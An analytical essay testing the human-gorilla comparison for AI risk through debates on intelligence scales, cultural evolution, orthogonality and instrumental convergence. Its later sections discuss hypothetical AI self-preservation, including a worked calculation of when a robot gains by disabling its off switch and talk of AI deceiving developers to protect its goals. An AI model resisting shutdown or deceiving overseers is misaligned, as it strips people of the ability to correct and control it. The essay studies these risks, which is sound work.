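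### No free lunch

Some critics think a scale of general intelligence is impossible in principle. In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, humans and octopuses each have intelligence specialised for being the kind of animal they are. He doubted that a human brain put into an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

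Yudkowsky replied with a coin-toss example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Suppose every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. After a thousand heads in a row, the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads, because the sequence that continues with heads and the one that continues with tails are equally likely. No method of prediction can do better than chance in such a world, so the theorem is true. In the real world, though, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is probably biased, and a method that accounts for this will do well.

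He then compares four methods of predicting coin tosses. The first always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias but terrible for one that lands heads 7% of the time. The second, Laplace's rule, estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far. It soon does almost as well on the first coin and can also learn the second. The third is a human. If the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a human can predict each toss almost perfectly, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads every time. The fourth, Solomonoff induction, is an ideal method that nobody could actually run. It considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favours the simple ones. Each method does well in a wider range of realistic environments than the one before it. Yudkowsky says that humans are more general than octopuses in the same sense, and that this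 is why people, but not octopuses, have walked on the Moon.

I think it is fair to say that Yudkowsky wins the argument about the theorem.

The problems people face have regularities, and some minds can exploit more of them than others. Chollet's essay also described the AI of 2017 as specialised in extremely narrow tasks such as Go. That was reasonable then, but a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss medical symptoms.

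The reply does not show that intelligence forms a single scale, though, and Yudkowsky claims only an "informal ordering" that holds between sufficiently distant milestones. If one method can detect a biased coin but not a repeating pattern, and another does the reverse, neither is more general. Humans and octopuses may be far enough apart to make clear which is more general, but many other pairs of minds are not.

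### A quantity nobody defines

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected more simply in a 2017 article that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but neither can simply be ranked as smarter or less smart than a person. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* singles out Kelly's article as particularly good.

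Chilson and Schwitzgebel turn this into a more careful argument. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. To give a system one score, someone would have to list all the kinds of goals and environments, decide how much each should count, and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, but another that was about equally reasonable would give a very different score. Here is an invented example with three abilities, each scored out of ten:

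| | Planning | Persuasion | Manual skill | Average | Average if planning counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| System A | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| System B | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

The human is smarter than System A on one average and less smart on the other, and nothing about their minds has changed.

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that podcast guests skip this problem and treat intelligence as "a quantity we can pour into a vessel". He says they slide from software that does one job well to software that is cleverer in general, and then to software that chooses its own goals. He wants hosts to ask which of the animal's properties the guest is attributing to the software, and how anyone established them.

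Brock accepts that serious definitions of intelligence exist, but they measure different things. Bostrom has used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end. Chollet later proposed "skill-acquisition efficiency", which is roughly how well a system learns new skills given what it already knew and how much practice it had. A program that needed millions of games to master chess might do very well on Bostrom's measure, at least within chess, and badly on Chollet's. So a guest who says that AI will be smarter than people could mean at least two different things, and perhaps only one of them is true.

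The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but doubted that the word "intelligence" helps at all. He expected programs to reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is. He did not think this would settle much, because people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. But he thought that simulating a large population of average humans at high speed would accelerate science. If so, a system could have enormous effects without being further along Yudkowsky's line than an ordinary person.

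### Mansions and shacks

Carlsmith anticipated this kind of objection in a footnote. He agrees that intelligence has many dimensions but denies that this prevents comparisons, since houses also differ in many ways and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. By "more intelligent than humans" he means only better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can replace it with that list.

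For example, System B in the table scores higher than the human on all three abilities, so it has the higher average whatever weights the abilities are given, as long as none is negative. Humans and gorillas are probably close to this case, since humans are better at almost every cognitive task that anyone would include in the comparison.

The mansion example is slightly different, because a mansion is not better in every respect. It costs more to heat and takes longer to clean, but people prefer it because they largely agree about what matters in a house. Someone who compares minds also has to say what matters, and that depends on the question. If the question is whether people could keep control of an AI, the relevant abilities might include planning, persuasion, finding flaws in computer security, and noticing when someone is lying. Sonar would not be relevant, since bats are better at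 it than humans and it gives them no control over what people do to their caves.

This weakens Kelly's objection and part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's. They expect people to keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two kinds of mind work differently, and they may well be right. But those advantages will protect people only if they involve something that the AI needs or that affects who is in control. Even then, a strong ability can sometimes make up for a weak one. System A has poor manual skill, but it might persuade or pay people to do manual work for it.

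All-round superiority is also less likely than it may sound. If an AI had an independent 95% chance of being better than people at each of 20 relevant abilities, its chance of being better at all 20 would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the abilities tend to rise together, the chance is higher, up to 95%. Evidence of common factors cannot prove that intelligence is one quantity, but it supports the species comparison by giving some reason to expect that an AI far ahead in several abilities will be ahead in many others. The different guessing rates suggest there will be exceptions.

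A superintelligence would, by definition, lead in nearly everything that matters, so this calculation isn't needed. A critic who says that intelligence has many dimensions is therefore arguing that such a system may never exist, or may arrive much later than systems that are brilliant at some things and poor at others. That is worth debating, but it doesn't show that the idea is meaningless.

Replacing "intelligence" with a list weakens the species comparison. Part of the human lead over gorillas is language, since gorillas in the wild have nothing much like it. An AI and a human would both have language, and the AI might just use it faster and better. Humans are ahead of gorillas on the list, as the AI would be ahead of humans, but humans might be in charge because of a kind of lead that AI would not have over people. A list also does not explain Carlsmith's example of the chimpanzees and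 the mice, since the chimpanzees are presumably ahead on most of it.

Claims about the size of the gap have the weakest support. Saying that AI will be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond gorillas requires a unit that applies to all three, and neither the primate studies nor the AI benchmarks provide one. Researchers can measure particular leads, such as by comparing how long a person and an AI take to find the same security flaw. But nobody knows how to add such leads together or compare the total with the difference between a gorilla and a person.

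## Why humans came to dominate other species

Humans have several advantages over gorillas, including language, bigger brains, and tools that their ancestors spent thousands of generations improving. How well the species comparison applies to AI depends on which of these advantages put humans in charge.

### Abler brains

The usual explanation is that humans are smarter than other animals. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes a detailed version of this explanation from Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Steven Pinker and their collaborators. In this account, other animals have "dedicated intelligence", a set of learning mechanisms that each suit one kind of problem in one kind of place. Humans also have "improvisational intelligence", which lets them reason about causes and effects, so they can design a trap for an animal that none of their ancestors ever met. Once somebody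 has designed the trap, everyone else can easily copy it.

If humans came to dominate other species because they reasoned better about causes, the comparison applies well to AI. An AI that was much better than people at this kind of reasoning could surprise them as people surprised the animals they trapped.

However, the dates do not fit this explanation well. People have had brains about as large as ours for roughly 200,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. Modern humans left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago and reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich add in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by creatures with limited minds and no cultural learning. Termite mounds are a fair example of such artefacts. So for most of our species'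 history, more capable brains gave humans only modest power over their surroundings.

Humans had some power even before farming, since hunter-gatherers cooked their food and helped wipe out the mammoths. Those who think the bigger brain was the real cause of human dominance can argue that its effects took a long time to appear. But if farming took nearly 190,000 years to begin, something else must have been missing.

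### What Franklin's men did not know

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues think that to dominate other species, humans also needed cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve over generations. Some of their evidence comes from European explorers who were stranded in places where other people lived well.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit, whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived there for centuries.

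There was food around King William Island, but it was hard to get. In winter an Inuit hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that a seal still used it, and feel its shape with a curved piece of antler. Then he covered most of the hole again, tethered a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved and he could harpoon the seal. To survive the wait he needed a parka made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Inuit, but in two years they didn't work any of this out. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He had the Netsilik teach him to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

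*Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes other expeditions whose members could not find water or make fire where foragers had done both for centuries.

These expeditions were not controlled experiments. Lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's crew, and land that feeds scattered families may not feed more than a hundred sailors who arrive together. Amundsen's success also depended on human intelligence, since a chimpanzee could not have learned to sew waterproof boots by spending two winters with the Netsilik. The human brain clearly matters, but this evidence suggests that it matters largely because it lets people learn from one another.

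People can even benefit from knowledge that nobody understands. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped the tedious steps would notice nothing wrong for a long time.

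Experiments with puzzle boxes suggest that children are well suited to this kind of learning. When an adult opens a box using some steps that plainly do nothing, children copy every step, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. Skipping steps that look pointless is more efficient with the box, but it would be dangerous when preparing manioc.

### Losing a technology

Groups that lose tools can struggle to reinvent them. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. Visitors in the 1850s and 1860s found that the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (a type of fishing spear), so they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in local streams. They remembered these tools but did not know how to make them. Around 1862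 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools, and the population, which had been shrinking, began to grow.

This is better evidence than Franklin's expedition because the Polar Inuit had grown up hunting in the region and had about forty years to solve the problem.

Henrich also built a mathematical model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. In a simple version, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. The learners fall short of that person by α on average. Their results also vary, and if β measures the spread, the best of N learners will be about β ln N above the average. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by

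β ln N − α

The group's skill rises only if its size, N, is greater than e^(α/β). If α is seven times β, the group needs about 1,100 people. For a slightly harder skill, with α eight times β, it needs about 3,000. People on a small island could therefore lose their most difficult crafts without becoming any less intelligent.

Researchers have criticised nearly every part of this model. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports the objection that the effect of population depends on an assumption about how skill varies. In the version above, the best of a million people is twice as far above average as the best of a thousand. If skill followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the best of the million would be only about 1.5 times as far above average as the best of the thousand. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes,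 2014) finds that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that some small populations have kept very complex technologies.

The Tasmanian case is in doubt. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a review of the archaeology found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but later made more complex things, including canoes. The paper also describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' planes. When each participant saw one person's plane, the planes improved over the generations, but no more than those of people who worked alone. When participants could learn from two or four people, the planes did not improve, possibly because participants had too much to keep in mind.

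The claim that bigger populations have better technology is shaky. The Polar Inuit example doesn't depend on it, since they lost the particular people who knew how to build a kayak.

### What an AI inherits

If cumulative culture explains human dominance, the gorilla comparison is much weaker, because people have a great deal of it and gorillas had almost none when humans spread into their forests. A brilliant machine that had to discover everything for itself might fare as badly as Franklin's expedition, whose men died in a part of the Arctic where Inuit lived by using knowledge passed down over generations.

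But developers train AI on what people have written, so it starts with much of human culture. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that somebody who had the code and computing power for a modern language model in 1950 might not have got much out of it, because there was no internet to train it on. This supports Henrich's view that humans owe much of their dominance to inherited knowledge. Training on human writing has also let AI pick up in a few years what humans took many thousands of years to learn.

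AI can also pass on knowledge in ways that people cannot. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, and most of what the expert knows is lost when they die. A company can copy a trained model in minutes, and the copy has all the original's skills. Another commenter imagines waking up for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be overwhelmed by the changes after a few such days. People might feel the same in a world full of AI systems that worked thirty times as fast as they did.

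In Henrich's equation, perfect copying makes α zero, so no group would be too small to keep a skill, and no epidemic could wipe out a technology while one copy survived. But identical copies vary very little, which makes β small, so a million of them would add less than a million different people would. Developers can restore some variety by giving the copies different training and problems. Some results would still take time, since the copies cannot learn how a drug affects patients over five years without waiting five years or finding a very good substitute.

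People can also learn from AI. Chimpanzees couldn't take up the bow when they saw humans using it, but the Polar Inuit adopted the kayak immediately. If an AI designs a better battery, people can usually build it and study how it works. This would slow the growth of the capability gap for as long as people could follow the AI's discoveries. (Whether they could follow a superintelligence is a separate question.)

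### Steps that happen once

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks the comparison fails for a more basic reason. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he argues that humans differ from chimpanzees by two "zero-to-one" steps. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one in which they can do physics, and from no cumulative technology to farms, books and power stations. Chimpanzees use tools, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that they have built up anything over generations beyond three-part tools.

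Vinding argues that humans have already taken two steps that nobody can take again, going from no physics to physics and from using only the energy in their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. People can already predict where the planets will be with great accuracy, so a superintelligence could improve those predictions only slightly, a far smaller gain than the first step. It could also generate more energy than people do, but that would not repeat the second step. Vinding accepts that AI may improve on all of this and says his argument is not a reason for complacency.

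If Vinding is right, the comparison loses most of its force, as it does if the threshold was general intelligence.

Vinding is probably right that these two steps are unrepeatable, but later steps could still be large. Britain began to colonise Tasmania in 1803, and within about thirty years the colonists had taken almost the whole island from its inhabitants. Both sides had language and cumulative technology, and the outcome can be explained without supposing that the British had better brains. The colonists had guns, ships and a constant supply of new arrivals, and they brought diseases. These are differences of degree in Vinding's sense, and they were enough for one group to decide what happened to the other. An AI might likewise gain that kind of power over humans without a zero-to-one lead.

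### How wide the human range is

Vinding also disputes scales of intelligence like the one Yudkowsky drew, which places the village idiot and Einstein almost together. He uses the example of chess, where Elo ratings predict players' results against one another. In the figures he gave in 2020, an early beginner has about 300 points and an expert 2,000 to 2,199. The highest human rating had been Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3,600.

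On these numbers, the beginner is more than 2,500 points below Carlsen, who is only about 700 below perfection. The line would suggest that the first gap is the smaller one. Computers also took a long time to cross the human range. They could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, by which time they had about a million times more computing power.

Yudkowsky has moved slightly towards this view. In 2021 he said that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein was "a little broader" than he used to think, because the AlphaGo programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to unbeatable. He also thought that AI was crossing the human range faster over time, since it had done so more quickly in Go than in chess.

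The chess figures are less comforting than they look. Under the Elo system, a player who is d points behind can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. At 718 points behind, the expected score is about 0.016. Over a hundred games, the best human player in history could hope for about three draws and no wins. The gap at the top is small compared with the whole human range, but it is large enough to lose nearly every game. The ceiling may also be peculiar to chess, because even a perfect player can't do better than checkmate or, against good enough play, a draw. Nobody knows of a similar limit in engineering or in making money.

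A wide range of human ability is a reason to expect a longer warning, with AI spending years at a mediocre and then a good human level before it overtakes the best people. It doesn't show that the best people would be safe afterwards.

### Thresholds nobody can name

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI would repeat the sudden rise of humans. The argument was that humans had advanced rapidly by biological standards, so AI might do the same. Ngo said he had once found this fairly compelling. He changed his mind after looking at the details, because the human rise seemed to have come partly from a sharp cultural shift that would be absent in AI training.

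Yudkowsky agreed that some causes would be missing but said that others would take their place. Human brains don't "scale and mesh", he said, whereas people could run more and more of an AI. He compared this to human communication, "but squared". Ngo replied that, at the time, it was quite difficult to improve a neural network's performance by giving it more computing power while it ran. That objection no longer holds up well, because developers now routinely let models work for longer on hard problems and run many of them as a team.

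Yudkowsky then argued more generally that complicated systems often have thresholds, and that people imagine smooth progress only because they don't know the details. In the human case, there turned out to be a threshold at something like communication or culture. He thought people should expect "some weird thresholds" in AI development too, even if nobody could say in advance what they would be.

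Ngo answered that if an AI can do nine of a job's ten steps, a person can do the tenth, so the AI's eventual mastery of that step won't suddenly change the world. He thought culture had been such a sharp threshold for humans because no other intelligent species was around to teach it to them, whereas AI can learn from humans. Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it was powerful enough to bypass human industry altogether.

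Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much intelligence human progress had needed. Ngo thought that many of the inventions behind civilisation, such as better ploughs, came from tinkering, but that nobody would have discovered relativity that way. Yudkowsky replied that humans are only barely intelligent enough to do science, since a less intelligent species that could do it would have done so first. Ngo suggested that early engines had not required deep principles, but Yudkowsky said that steam engines did not work until the mathematics of heat was there. The history of steam engines supports Ngo, since Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824.

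Ngo is more convincing about the past, which weakens the gorilla comparison as evidence that raw intelligence brings power. His argument about the future holds as long as people still have something to add. Once AI can do all ten steps, they don't, and automating the last step might matter a great deal. Yudkowsky's thresholds, if they exist, would restore much of the comparison's force. But anyone can propose an unnamed threshold for any technology, and one example from human history is weak evidence of how often they occur.

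### Power and tools

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, emphasizes technology instead. They argue that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters in a loss of control. Human biology has changed little since ancestral times, so they attribute people's present power to better knowledge and tools. By that standard, people who can alter the climate are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

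AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it is wrong to compare AI with unaided humans. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where machines are far ahead of people. For example, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at these tasks.

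If they are right, the comparison is weaker, because people can use AI in a way that gorillas never could use human technology. Their own example shows where this difference might stop mattering. They accept that a human teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. The person is still acting with the help of AI, but the program supplies all the good moves. They attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant to most work.

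In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, objects to the idea that people are near the limit. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting skill in 1980 would have named professional pundits, the group argues, and in 2010 would have named the best individual amateurs, whom researchers had by then identified. Teams with simple software have since become the state of the art. The group grants that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields, but sees no reason for the limit to be exactly where people are now. That seems right, although it leaves open how far above people the limit is.

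The history of technology also fits a less reassuring reading. Every tool that gave humans power over animals, such as the bow, needed a human to use it, so the power went to the user. AI agents can already write software, run it and act on the results with little help. If they came to operate most laboratories, factories and power stations, they would be using the technology that makes humans powerful, and the analogy with humans' dominance over other species would become somewhat stronger again.

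Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely. They want people to limit the power that AI gains from those capabilities, for example by giving each system access only to what it needs for its task. Gorillas could not limit human power this way, because they owned nothing that humans had to ask them for. People own the computers, money and machinery that an AI would need, and could keep it from gaining power for as long as they were willing and able to withhold these resources.

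## Whether greater intelligence brings goals of its own

Comparisons between species cannot show what a very capable system without wants would do, because every animal in them has wants as well as abilities. Natural selection soon eliminates animals that do not eat, flee or mate, and even the mother in Hinton's example looks after her baby because of an evolved drive. Gorillas lost much of their forest because humans wanted the land and the timber. A highly intelligent species that wanted nothing would have left the forest alone. *The selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that natural selection produced both humans and gorillas but will not have produced an AI. Two equally intelligent entities could have completely different aims, and one with no aims might do nothing.

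The gorilla argument therefore applies only to AI with goal-directed agency, which means choosing actions, guided by a model of the world, because they bring about certain outcomes. Carlsmith calls nearly the same thing "agentic planning" and illustrates it with people planning a trip to San Francisco or working out the safest way to cut down a tree. AlphaGo also counts, since it looks ahead to the results of its moves. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't count, and neither does a program that only writes a business plan on request. Carlsmith worries mainly about planners that also have "strategic awareness", meaning that they could work out what would happen if they had more computing power or stopped people from turning them off. AlphaGo lacks this because it models only the Go board.

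### An instinct that AI never evolved

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the critics' case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that an AI would not want to take over the world. In their view, intelligence helps an agent reach a goal but does not provide the goal. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts, but AI did not go through that process, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They think people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together during our history as often violent primates.

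Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might not connect intelligence with seeking dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. Males of both species sometimes fight over females, so they think dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

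All these examples concern rank within a species. Elephants with no hierarchy can still flatten trees that other animals live in. Zador and LeCun have a good answer to anyone who fears a machine that craves power, but humans displaced gorillas without craving power over them, because they wanted the forest land that the gorillas were using.

The psychologist Steven Pinker also argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Stories of AI disaster, he says in a remark quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He has suggested that AI might just as well develop along female lines, and solve problems with no desire to run society. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) objects that this only answers one speculation with another. That is right, but Pinker only has to show that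 intelligence does not automatically bring a wish to dominate, which doesn't require predicting what AI will be like.

### Breeding AI like dogs

In *Irrational AI-nxiety* (Quillette, 2017), the psychologist Edward Clint argues that greater intelligence does not bring greater aggression. Pandas, sloths and baleen whales are vastly smarter than wasps and centipedes but not more aggressive, and he thinks even an extremely powerful AI could have as little ambition as a three-toed sloth. Clint thinks people fear AI, like aliens and ghosts, because our ancestors often had good reason to be wary of unfamiliar minds. He regards aggression as a complicated adaptation that takes thousands or millions of years of selection to build, so he does not expect it to appear in AI by accident. People bred dogs to serve them, and he argues that they will make AI to serve them too.

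Explaining a fear does not show that it is mistaken. People may well have inherited a fear of snakes, and some snakes are venomous.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer the argument about dogs sarcastically, saying that of course no dog from a good home has ever been dangerous. In an earlier survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy compared proving that an AI is safe with proving that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone. He thinks the proof is impractical for the dog and would be harder still for a much more capable agent. Clint could reply that people live happily with hundreds of millions of dogs without asking for proof. But a dog that attacks someone is a single animal that a few adults can usually overpower, whereas if a company copies a faulty AI system a million times, every copy has the same fault.

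In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich take the comparison with dogs more seriously. They call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats barely qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems qualify, at least so far, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. But Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have deliberately bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

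Boudry and Friederich reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will give AI the drives that Zador and LeCun say it lacks. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that the differences affect how many offspring or copies they leave, and that the offspring or copies inherit the differences. Hendrycks thinks competing AI systems will meet these conditions and that the selfish ones will win. Boudry and Friederich point out that dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so the traits that selection produces depend on who does the selecting. They accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that copy themselves and compete for computing time without human supervision.

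A dog does not know what its breeder is looking for, but an AI might, and could behave well until its developers release it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. This reply succeeds against Hendrycks. However, an AI with an ordinary goal might also have a reason to deceive its developers if it expected them to change that goal. Boudry and Friederich set that possibility aside as outside the scope of their paper, though most people who argue that AI poses a risk rely on it.

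### Services instead of agents

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in a 2019 report that people could have superhuman AI without building a superhuman agent. They could use many AI services, each made for a limited task such as translating a document or designing a component, with no single system pursuing goals of its own. An animal combines perception, memory, planning and wants in one body, so comparisons with animals cannot show whether AI has to combine them too.

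Carlsmith accepts much of this. Translation and protein classification do not seem to require an agent, and he thinks people have often been wrong to argue that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it. But he expects strong incentives to build agents. Running a successful experiment or selling a product requires choosing actions for their results, often in unfamiliar situations, and an AI that can't do this is much less useful. He also thinks agents might take the fewest resources to train, or that agency might develop in a sophisticated system without anyone intending it.

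Services can also combine to form an agent. In Carlsmith's example, a company automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The arrangement as a whole is trying to raise the company's earnings, even though no single part is. Drexler's design still has an advantage because people can check what passes from one part to the next, though a company in a hurry may prefer to remove the checks.

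Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so Carlsmith was right that there would be demand for them. The services view remains a reasonable proposal for how to build AI, but it no longer describes everything that people build.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The argument for it has four steps:

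1. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is skill at finding means to ends.
2. A system that uses this skill needs some standard for ranking the outcomes it predicts.
3. Someone could change the standard and leave the system's skill at predicting and searching as it was.
4. A high level of skill therefore does not determine what the system is trying to achieve.

For example, a programmer could reverse the scores that a chess program gives to positions. The program would then look ahead just as well as before, but it would choose moves that lead toward a loss.

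The third step is easy for a chess program because the programmer wrote the scoring rule separately. It may be harder for a neural network that learned its knowledge and its goals together. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who doubts that such systems "nicely factor into utility function and intelligence". But the thesis only requires that the combinations be possible, not that developers can choose them easily.

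Others object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and do it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this objection assumes that moral truths exist, that the machine could know them, and that knowing them would move it to act. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since plenty of people do things they know are wrong.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun all accept something close to the orthogonality thesis. They use it to argue that a superintelligence need not want power, and Bostrom uses it to argue that a superintelligence need not want what is good for people. Both conclusions follow, but the thesis is about which minds are possible, so it is not evidence of which kind developers are likely to build.

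### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro supply the missing link with an argument called instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain intermediate ones:

1. An agent chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome.
2. For most outcomes, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and has more money or computing power.
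3. A sufficiently capable agent will notice this.
4. Unless something outweighs these advantages, it will therefore try to protect itself and gain resources, whatever its final goal is.

Boudry and Friederich quote Omohundro's conclusion that, unless people deliberately build them otherwise, "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation". On this argument, AIs would have this drive even if nobody installed it and natural selection did not produce it.

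LeCun rejects the last step. Yampolskiy quotes him on a robot that is told to fetch coffee and supposedly destroys everything in its path and stops people from turning it off. LeCun says its engineers would have to be extremely talented to build something so effective, and extremely stupid to give it no safeguards. Yampolskiy replies that LeCun ignores research on how such drives arise.

A small calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose the robot has a chance p of getting the coffee if nobody interferes, and a chance q that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is (1 − q)p. If it disables the switch, its chance is p − c, where c is whatever the attempt costs it. It does better by disabling the switch if

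qp > c.

Let p be 0.9 and q be 0.05, so that disabling the switch is worth 0.045. A clumsy robot with a 10% chance of breaking itself in the attempt has an expected loss of 0.09, so it should leave the switch alone. A more skilful robot with a 1% chance has an expected loss of 0.009, so it should disable the switch. The robots have the same goal and neither is afraid of being turned off; the more skilful one resists because it is less likely to break itself in the attempt.

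LeCun's safeguards would increase c, for example by penalising the robot whenever it touches the switch. This may work for a coffee robot, but with a more capable agent, the engineers would also have to anticipate less obvious ways to avoid being switched off, such as persuading someone not to use the switch.

Critics also question how far the argument extends. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report the objections that an agent may reach its goal without more resources, may use tools instead of improving itself, or may settle for a good enough result because time is short. They reply that these are other ways for machines to dominate, but that doesn't answer the objections, because an agent that stops once it has the coffee isn't dominating anyone. The objections are strong for tasks with a clear end but weaker for a goal such as increasing a company's profits, because there is always more profit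 to make.

None of this requires hostility, as Harris argued with his ants. The science writer Michael Shermer had argued that a machine would need aggression to wipe out humanity. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply to him, that a heat-seeking missile turns towards a warm vehicle without feeling aggressive.

### What is left for the animals to do

Neither list of steps mentions an animal. LeCun and Omohundro disagree about what engineers can build into a planner, so facts about gorillas or other apes don't help a reader judge whether a step is true.

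Animals are poor evidence even for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals tend to protect themselves and gain resources. A gorilla runs from a leopard because it is afraid, not because it has worked out that dying would stop it from achieving its other goals. Humans do sometimes reason this way, and people with different ambitions nearly all want money, for instance. But natural selection would probably have made humans want resources and status anyway, so their behaviour is about as likely whether or not instrumental convergence is true.

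### Ranking minds by coherence

Instrumental convergence depends on an agent having a goal stable enough to plan around. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that greater intelligence leads to such stability. He observes that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, pursue inconsistent goals, change their minds and sabotage themselves. He proposed a "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and tested it with a survey.

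Fourteen scientists he knew took part, most of them with research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four drew up lists totalling 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group judged how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as pursuing a single fixed goal, how consistent its goals were, and how far it was from being a hot mess. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entities on both qualities.

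One group ranked entities by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be the ones that the second ranked as less coherent. This was true of living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. At the same estimated intelligence, the raters judged the models to be far less coherent than living creatures.

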